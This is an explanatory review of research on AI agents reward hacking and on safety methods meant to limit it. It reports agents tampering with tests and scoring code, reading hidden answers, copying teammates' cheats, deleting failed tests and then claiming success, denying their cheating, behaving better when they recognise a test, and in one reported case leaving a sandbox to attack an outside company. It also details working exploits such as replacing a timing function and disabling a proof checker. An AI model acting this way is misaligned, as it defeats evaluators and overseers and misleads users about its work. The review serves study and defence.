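A model would not rewrite a board file by accident while choosing a chess move. But the instruction was to win, and a model could have read that as permission to use any means. Ordinary play also earned nothing, so even a hack that seldom worked would have been a better choice. The study therefore can't show whether models would give up an honest success to exploit a glitch. The hack didn't require one precise edit, since many different edited boards would have given the model a winning position, and the hard part was thinking to edit the file.

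In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because agents could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks but usually not in the others. In one case where the score depended on speed, the model replaced the function that the scoring program used to read the clock, so its own program appeared to run faster than it did.

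### Telling a deliberate exploit from an accident

When a program passes its tests for the wrong reason, the agent that wrote it may have cheated or made an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deals with this ambiguity by changing the tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. A program that follows the description fails, so any program that passes must have departed from it. On one version built from real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

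Passing a test that contradicts the description doesn't prove bad faith, because a human programmer who noticed the conflict might decide that the description was out of date. A model that rewrites the test file, or makes its program recognise the test and return a stored answer, is harder to excuse.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three ways of detecting such tricks and checked them against human review: tests hidden from the agent, another language model judging the agent's work, and a search for edited test files. The language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases. The hidden tests added little, which makes sense because a program with stored answers and a genuine attempt with a bug can both fail them.

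Many models also write out their reasoning, which can show whether they misunderstood the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function used for grading. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a 2026 survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that 72% of the cheating episodes in that benchmark included an explicit rationale, and that the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The survey also reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain those cases.

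Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them denied cheating.

### Planted bugs and hidden answers

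Some agents cheat by exploiting a fault in a program, and others by opening a file that contains the answers. In the second case, every command works as designed. A student can also read an answer sheet left on a teacher's desk, so this kind of cheating is weak evidence that software differs from physical environments.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested agents in 21 text games, each paired with a small mock file system that the agent could access. In some games, the researchers hid a file containing the solution. In others, they planted a bug in the game's rules and left the source code where the agent could read it. Two-player games included other opportunities to cheat, such as a file with the opponent's instructions. Because the researchers planted every opportunity, a program could record when an agent used one.

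The study tested 12 models, with five trials per game. Each trial consisted of three games in a row. The table shows how often six of the models cheated, as a share of trials.

| Model | Read a hidden answer | Exploited a planted bug | Honest games won where an answer was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 73% |
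| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 72% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 66% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 61.1% |

All 12 models exploited planted bugs at least sometimes, including three that never read a hidden answer. This difference may exist because developers have trained models not to open answer files, which are easy to recognise, while using a bug looks more like playing well. The games' ordinary instructions gave only the rules and did not forbid using bugs.

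The detection method counts an agent as cheating as soon as it reads the hidden file, even if it was only looking around. With a bug, the agent counts as cheating only if it exploits the bug, but an agent that had never read the code might occasionally do this by accident.

The bug results also come from only five games, or about 25 trials per model. If a model's true rate were 35%, chance alone could easily produce a measured rate between 16% and 54%. Chance could therefore explain most of the differences between models in that column, but not the gap between 0% and 56.3% for hidden answers.

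The researchers varied the difficulty of three of the games, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. This fits the larger benefit of cheating when honest play is less likely to win. A cheat that always works raises the win rate by 10 percentage points if honest play wins 90% of the time, and by 80 points if it wins 20% of the time.

Telling the models to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but neither eliminated it. Raising the stakes had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less when threatened with replacement if they lost.

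### A search for answers that were not there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine models on repair tasks with no answers available for them to find. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and each model attempted each task three times. Benchmarks of this kind usually start from an old copy of a project, just before a programmer fixed a fault. If the benchmark's builders copy the project's history carelessly, it may still contain the later fix. Gui removed all such history, blocked internet access and let the agents only read files and propose a repair.

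Nearly every model still searched for the answer on at least some tasks. A typical agent first tried to solve the problem and searched when it got stuck. It looked for later versions in the project's history, then in the raw storage underneath that history, and finally across the rest of the computer. Searches were rare on easy tasks.

Gui counted a search as cheating only if the agent was looking for information from after the starting point or for the answer itself. Listing the project's whole history counted as honest, because programmers do this routinely. Writing a fix the model remembered from training also counted as honest.

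Cheating is sometimes hard to distinguish from legitimate work. One task was to repair a package for Arch Linux, and one of the suspicious patterns was querying Arch's package manager, which a conscientious engineer might also do. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, so the results are weak evidence of how often models search for answers in everyday work.

The models searched even though there was nothing to find, so these searches are useful evidence although none of them exploited a glitch. Gui concludes that the behaviour is a "learned shortcut", which models acquire during training in environments that do leak the answer.

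### Copying another agent's cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also tested three models on ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in memory. The models often played several games before cheating by reading the hidden answer, but after the first time they almost always did it again. Comparing games before and after the first cheat is partly misleading, because the trials that already contain a cheat come disproportionately from the models most inclined to cheat.

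*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that controlled what agents saw. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their team's submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

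The cheating carried over to new work when Vaid later gave agents a different problem and a blank record. The cheating rate was 70% among agents previously shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had also been blank. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Agents with a shared record can learn exploits from one another, much as speedrunners soon adopt a technique that one player discovers. If only one agent in a thousand would find a particular exploit unaided, the exploit would seem unimportant in tests of individual agents, but it could be common by the second round in a team of a thousand that shares a record.

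### The December 2026 results

The newest comparison is far more favourable to some models. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and each variant ran five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

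| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Four models with publicly released weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance.

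These results are strong evidence that a capable agent won't necessarily take every shortcut that earns reward. The tasks did contain shortcuts, since other models used them in more than half of their runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available. Some of the most capable of these language models cheat the least, whereas in Pan and colleagues' simulations, greater capability often led to more exploitation of a flawed reward.

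Besides glitches, the test counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal gives the example of an agent assigned to free space in a shared file store. The delete command worked as designed, but the agent used it to remove a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

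An average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many scenarios involve a real fault in a program. The rate of cheating also doesn't show whether a model recognised the scenario as a test.

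At least one model cheated less when told that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test environment built to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

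Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 7% when it knows about the test. If it recognised nine in ten runs as tests, the measured cheating rate would be about 10%. The true gap between the 34% and 7% rates could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs even without the extra line.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment, one in which Fable 5.2 does cheat. But a second result points the same way. On a broader benchmark of tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave them the same score. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark. In the writer's judgement, it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly in environments that it can recognise as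 traps.

The newest models probably have low rates both because they cheat less and because they are better at recognizing tests. We don't yet know how much of the improvement comes from each, and there is no similar published comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cheating can be serious even when it is rare. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark left their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

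Records of everyday use are less artificial than tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% a severe attempt to evade monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted. This is similar to cheating on a benchmark, but few real sessions have an automatic score to exploit, so these rates do not estimate how often the agents would use a glitch that raised their score.

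### The environment's payoffs and the model's training

Agents may exploit glitches because the environment rewards them for it, or because training has made a model inclined to look for glitches. Researchers can test the first explanation by keeping the model fixed and changing the environment. In METR's tests, for example, o3 cheated over 40 times as often where the scoring program was visible. In the Wordle tests, making the game harder increased cheating by the same model.

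Keeping the environment fixed and changing the model tests the second explanation. Gray Swan's 20 models faced the same scenarios and cheated at very different rates. Their abilities also differed, so a weak model might cheat more because it succeeds less often when it works honestly. The hidden-answer games don't fit that pattern. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 never read the answer and won 60% and 46% of their honest games, while o3 and Grok 4.1 Fast often read it and won 74% and 66% of theirs. These win rates are inflated for models that cheat on the hardest games, because only their easier games are counted, but there is still no sign that the weaker players cheated more.

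*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found cheating rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. It also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both were built from the same underlying network, but R1-Zero received much heavier reinforcement learning, and it cheated substantially more on identical tasks. This comparison is more informative than one across unrelated models because it removes most other differences, although V3 had also been trained to follow instructions and R1-Zero had not.

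Gui's and Vaid's experiments both change the payoff. Nearly every model in Gui's tasks searched for the answer, although searching could not succeed. The agents did not know this, so a search may have seemed worthwhile. Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. If agents responded purely to payoff, they would have stopped copying a cheat marked as rejected, but most still copied it. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Payoff did make some difference, because nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted.

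The two explanations overlap, because training is also a series of environments that reward certain actions. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers must design training tasks to stop models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If many training tasks expose their answers, a model is rewarded for searching for them, and it may keep searching later when this is no longer rewarded. Faisal also describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

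In the cleanest test, researchers would train one copy of a model on tasks with exploitable faults and another copy on the same tasks with the faults repaired, then give both copies new tasks with and without faults. The copies should behave alike if only the payoffs in the new tasks matter, but if training matters, the copy trained on faulty tasks should cheat more and keep looking for faults even where there are none.

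On present evidence, the payoff explains fairly well when a given model cheats, and training explains why models differ so much in the same environment. Knowing that an environment is full of glitches is therefore not enough to predict what a language-model agent will do in it. Environments like this are common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past exploits of agent benchmarks into eight recurring types of flaw, then built a system that directs coding agents to look for more. According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, their work showed that agents can get nearly perfect scores on some of the main benchmarks by hacking alone.

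### Written rules and laws of nature

In a 2026 study, language models found loopholes in simulated regulations on drug patents, salary caps and deep-sea mining. None of these subjects is software, so the important difference may be between rules that people write and laws of nature, rather than between software and matter. People write rules with certain situations in mind, but the wording also applies to situations they never considered. Laws of nature such as gravity have no gap between wording and purpose, because nobody wrote them.

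People have long found such loopholes without computers. The National Hockey League limits how much each team can spend on players, and in 2010 it counted a long contract toward that limit at its average value per season. That year the New Jersey Devils offered Ilya Kovalchuk 102 million dollars over 17 seasons, an average of 6 million a season. He would have received 95 million in the first ten seasons, or 9.5 million a season, and only 550,000 dollars in each of the last five, which would have ended when he was 44. The league rejected the contract, and an arbitrator upheld the decision.

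This was a loophole by the intent definition, but not an isolated payoff peak. Each extra cheap season lowered the average slightly, so a team could have found the trick by gradual improvement. Other written rules have sharp thresholds, such as a tax exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees. Such a threshold is a cliff like the one in the knapsack problem, with a wide range of sizes on either side. The written-rules hypothesis therefore explains why an environment has unintended solutions, but not why some software glitches yield so much more reward than every similar action.

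Part of the reason is probably that a program applies its rules automatically. The arbitrator could reject a contract for defeating the purpose of the limit, even though it fitted the wording. The console running Ocarina of Time carried out the player's false instructions because nothing in it could reject them. A program also responds in a fraction of a second, whereas Kovalchuk's team waited weeks for a ruling on a single attempt.

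The hypothesis fits several of the physical cases, where a human description of a physical system did not match the system itself. Thompson's circuit and Rowhammer both depended on electronic behavior that the chips' specifications left out. The Roomba drove backwards because its reward depended on a bumper signal, which was a stand-in for avoiding collisions.

Written rules don't always contain a useful loophole. The rules of chess are short and cover every legal position, and engines have played enormous numbers of games without finding a way around them. The models Palisade tested didn't find one either, and instead attacked the program that stored the board.

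The regulation study can't show whether loopholes succeed because of the written rules alone or because enforcement is automatic, since its simulated regulator is also software. A better experiment would use the same regulations in two versions. In one, a program would approve every proposal that meets the wording, and in the other, human officials could reject abuses. If the written rules alone matter, models should propose similar loopholes in both versions. If automatic enforcement matters, far more loopholes should succeed with the program, and models trained under the human officials should gradually stop proposing them.

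## Safety methods that depend on similar actions having similar results

A human official can reject an abuse after seeing it, but many AI safety methods try to prevent abuses in advance by keeping an agent's behaviour close to what people already consider acceptable. This works only if behaviour that is close under the chosen measure also has similar results. Other methods remove glitches from the agent's environment.

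### Safe exploration in robotics

An engineer tuning a controller on a real drone wants to find better settings without crashing the drone. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with settings the engineer knows are safe and gradually adds to them. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) adapted SafeOpt to handle several safety limits at once, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle.

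Suppose the drone must not touch a wall, and changing a setting by one unit changes the drone's clearance by at most 4 metres. If the clearance is 2 metres at a setting of 0, every setting between 0 and 0.5 must be safe, because a change of less than 0.5 reduces the clearance by less than 2 metres. If the engineer then tests 0.4 and measures a clearance of 1.2 metres, the safe region extends to 0.7.

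Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt calculates a range of likely values for each setting and uses the pessimistic end to judge safety. According to *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023), SafeOpt considers only safe settings that might be the best or enlarge the safe region, and tests the one with the widest range.

Berkenkamp and colleagues report that their version tuned a real four-rotor drone quickly and safely. If its assumptions hold, the whole series of tests stays safe with high probability. The search finds only the best setting it can reach safely, so it would also miss a glitch that lay beyond a band of settings that cause crashes.

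In software, these methods fail when they infer the safety of an untested action from a tested one. For example, the Bumblebee installer's intended command can serve as the safe starting point, with distance measured in characters. A harmless command scores 1 for safety, a command that deletes the system's programs scores −1, and the limit is 0. One extra space in the intended command lowers the score from 1 to −1, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 2 per character. The safe region then extends at most half a character, which rules out every new command. If the engineer wrongly assumed a constant of 0.1, the method would approve every command within ten characters, including the one that deletes `/usr`.

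A better metric would compare commands by the files they would delete. The system would have to identify those files before running the command, and the metric would still miss any harm its designer had not thought to include. A continuity proof could provide a reliable constant for some parts of a program, but rarely for a whole system.

The constant is a problem for robots too. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case value is typically so large that the safe region can't grow. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped the explicit constant and used a statistical model's range of likely values instead. But the guarantees for such models require a limit on the function's "RKHS norm", a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025)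 cites experiments in which setting this limit too low led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of methods that depend on such a limit in practice.

Newer methods, including *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimate the norm from data. They still need assumptions about untested settings, because a spike between two tests does not appear in the data. SafeOpt's guarantee holds however long the search runs if its assumptions are right, but if they are wrong, each further test adds to the risk of an accident.

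### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers often train a language model to earn a high score from a reward model, a separate network that learns from human judgments. Because the reward model makes mistakes, many developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting policy. They usually measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new policy takes action x with probability P(x) and the starting policy takes it with probability Q(x), then

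KL divergence = sum over all actions of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero for two identical policies. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on what the actions do.

Suppose a glitch gives a reward of 1,000,000 and every other action gives 1. The starting policy triggers the glitch once in a million attempts, so its average reward is about 2. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds 0.001 × log(1,000), or about 0.0069 nats, to the KL divergence from the starting policy. The slightly lower probability of all other actions subtracts about 0.0010, so the total is about 0.006 nats. The table compares this with an environment in which the same rare action gives a reward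 of only 2.

| Payoff of the rare action | Average reward before | Average reward after | Divergence | β needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000001 | 1.001 | 0.006 nats | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,001 | 0.006 nats | 169,000 |

A given policy change produces the same divergence in both environments, but the penalty must be about a million times stronger to cancel the gain from the glitch.

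The best policy can also change abruptly as the penalty weakens. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of the glitch by e^(r/β), where r is the glitch's extra reward. Lowering β from 100,000 to 50,000 raises the share of attempts in which it triggers the glitch from about 2% to 99.8%.

The penalty also depends on how rarely the starting policy uses the exploit. Making an exploit nearly certain incurs a penalty of about 13.8 nats if the starting policy uses it once in a million attempts, but only 2.3 nats if the policy already uses it once in ten. A model that learned many exploits before the penalised training began would therefore face a weaker deterrent.

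### Heavy-tailed rewards

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that in some environments a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward under any KL limit above zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem requires the starting policy's rewards to be heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any such distribution with a finite average, there is another whose average is as high as desired and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as desired.

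Their proof raises the chance of a reward above some high threshold t to c/t. Each of those rewards exceeds t, so together they add at least about c to the average. Suppose c is 1,000 and the original chance of a reward above t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. The divergence is then about 0.02 nats when t is a million and about 0.00003 nats when t is a billion. If the original chance is e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence for the same change is about 1,000 nats at both thresholds.

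Kwa and colleagues then treat the reward as the true value of an action plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies earn enormous rewards while being no more useful than the starting model. If both are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They concede that independence seems not to hold in practice. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separately proved that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether heavy optimisation can be counterproductive.

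The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't apply to rewards with an upper limit, including the glitch that gives a reward of a million, though that example shows that a large enough limit causes much the same problem. Coding tasks that give a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing avoid this problem, but a weak penalty may still fail to stop an agent from cheating on them.

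To test whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues used them to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which means they were light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and they acknowledge that a stronger search might find some that raise the reward more.

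Later searches did find strings that fool reward models. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a model to produce nonsense that scores well. Two versions of the attack produced nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answers 97.6% and 100% of the time on a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. A random sample of ordinary text would be very unlikely to include such strings.

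High-scoring gibberish does not by itself defeat a KL penalty, because an ordinary model almost never writes it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. When they ran a similar attack under a KL penalty, the rewards became heavier-tailed. However, their reward model processed the attacker's output using a different vocabulary, so text that was natural for the attacker could be gibberish to the reward model. The exploit therefore probably incurred a much smaller KL penalty than it would in normal training.

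### Stricter limits on rare actions

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an action's probability more heavily. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the sum of P(x)²/Q(x). In the example above, raising the glitch's probability to one in a thousand gives an order-2 divergence of 0.69, compared with a KL divergence of 0.006. If the limit stays at 0.006, the average reward can rise only to about 80 instead of 1,000.

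To test this, they made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. Under the KL penalty, the distorted reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, that score typically rose and levelled off. The stronger model stood in for human judgment, so the experiment can't rule out exploits that fool both models.

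Another option, from the LessWrong discussion *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, is to cap how much more likely any action can become. With a tenfold cap, the glitch in the example can raise the average reward only to about 11. A cap on single steps is much weaker if an exploit takes several steps, because six tenfold increases make the whole sequence a million times more likely.

Developers can also limit the reward itself. Kwa and colleagues point out that researchers often clip each change in an Atari score to between −1 and 1. But a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be rewarded no more for a huge gain than for a smaller one that reaches the limit, and penalized no more for a huge loss than for a smaller one that does.

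Some systems generate several answers and choose one by its reward score. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how strongly this choice favours the top score, depending on the tail of the scores for each prompt. The paper uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that many answers score near the maximum, so a lone glitch would count as a light tail and the method would favour the highest score.

### Repairing training environments

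Developers can also repair the environment so that exploits no longer earn reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe doing this while training a language model to work in teams across 147 environments. They assumed the model would use anything the environment allowed, and checked records of its behaviour every one to three days. They made 305 fixes in 114 code repositories. Many of these addressed crashes or incorrect grading rather than exploits. The table lists the exploitable flaws.

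| Flaw | Repositories fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gave away answers | 60 | Error reports named the hidden tests |
| A constant answer scored well | 16 | Printing "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score |
| Another program could do the work | 15 | A server supposedly written in Rust just started one written in Python |
| The solution was within reach | 14 | A project's history contained the later fix |
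| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour | 11 | Losing play could score as well as winning play |
| Stored answers passed the tests | 2 | A table of outputs scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest program |

Several of these exploits needed little precision, so agents could find them by trial and error. When one exploit was blocked, agents often found another. After the team removed later fixes from one environment's project histories, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others.

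A repair lasts longer if it removes what a whole family of exploits depends on. One environment renamed the variables in its test programs to catch agents using stored answers. An agent built a table of stored answers that ignored variable names, and the table matched all 518 altered programs. Changing the programs' structure as well made the table miss 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues consider generating new programs for every test the only complete fix.

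*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used an AI agent to search its coding environments for exploits before training its MiMo models. Developers fixed the exploits the agent found, and the process was repeated until it could find no more. During training, a grader gave zero reward to any attempt it confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, but each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so even a 1% rate would mean about 250 hacks per step. The rate also excludes hacks that the grader missed. The published training objective has no KL penalty, so prevention depended heavily on the environments and the grader.

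A stronger attacker can find exploits that a weaker one missed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used models to search 49 programming tasks from a public benchmark for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's real fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% on average. Both models had seen part of the real fix. Without it, the newer model's rate was 32.0%.

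Some of those patches may be harmless alternatives to the real fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the task description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The stronger attacker still found about 2.7 times as many hackable tasks.

Extensive repairs can leave many exploits behind. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing tasks. Rajan then found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One supposed repair was a table of answers to the 16 queries the tests used. In other environments, by contrast, an attacking agent with an hour per task failed on all 61 scientific tasks it finished.

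Repairs can also introduce faults. Of 105 new tests that a language model wrote to block exploits, 65 rejected the correct fix. In another run, an AI judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan therefore recommends running every new test on both the correct fix and the exploit. This procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one public training set. Each of these tests blocks a known exploit, but a better attacker may find a different one.

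### Memory-safe languages

The Ocarina of Time exploit began when the game kept writing to memory that had belonged to a deleted rock. A program written in a memory-safe language can't do this. The Rust compiler rejects code that might use an object after deleting it, and a Rust program checks that a position in a list exists before reading it. That check would have stopped Heartbleed, a bug that sent out whatever was in memory past the end of a message.

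Google found that memory-safety flaws in Android, its phone operating system, fell from 76% of all vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as programmers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. In 2025, Google estimated that Android's Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The true ratio is uncertain because the Rust estimate rests on a single flaw in about five million lines, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But the difference is too large for these limitations to explain all of it.

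The guarantee assumes that the compiler is correct and that programmers don't misuse the exceptions the language allows. Rust, for example, lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to turn off some checks. Zarov and colleagues banned such code in their Rust environments because it could start other programs without the researchers' checks detecting it.

If these assumptions hold, a stronger search can't find memory faults in the protected code, because the language rules them out. But it can still find other exploits. The Python server exploit in the table above needed no memory fault, and neither did Mario's backward long jump, which came from a missing speed limit. Memory safety also doesn't guarantee that a program keeps running. The Cloudflare software that failed in November 2025 was written in Rust, and it stopped when the file exceeded its limit.

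### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every allowed input. The 64-bit program with one special value has too many inputs to test, but a proof can cover all of them. If the proof and its assumptions are right, even a far stronger search will find no violation.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported on a tool that tested C compilers by generating random programs. It found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a formally verified core. The tool found bugs in earlier versions of CompCert's unverified parts, but after about six years of processor time it had found no case in which the verified core translated a program wrongly.

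Proofs can take a lot of work. The proof covering about 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years. That was in 2009, before AI systems could help write such proofs.

Every proof also depends on things outside it. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating computers, mostly where verified code met unverified code. A proof about a program also usually assumes that memory keeps its contents, so Rowhammer can break the program without contradicting the proof. Dullien's proof for the password array is unusual because it allows for one flipped bit, but it doesn't cover more than one.

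An agent rewarded for producing proofs may attack the proof checker. Rajan describes a task in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that accepted an invalid proof after an attacker added code that turned off Lean's core check. Running the core check in a separate program that the agent can't modify would block this attack. Zarov and colleagues found a checker that compared only the types of definitions, so an agent could change what the definitions meant.

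The specification can also be wrong. A proof that CoastRunners awards points exactly as its designers specified would not stop a boat from circling the lagoon.
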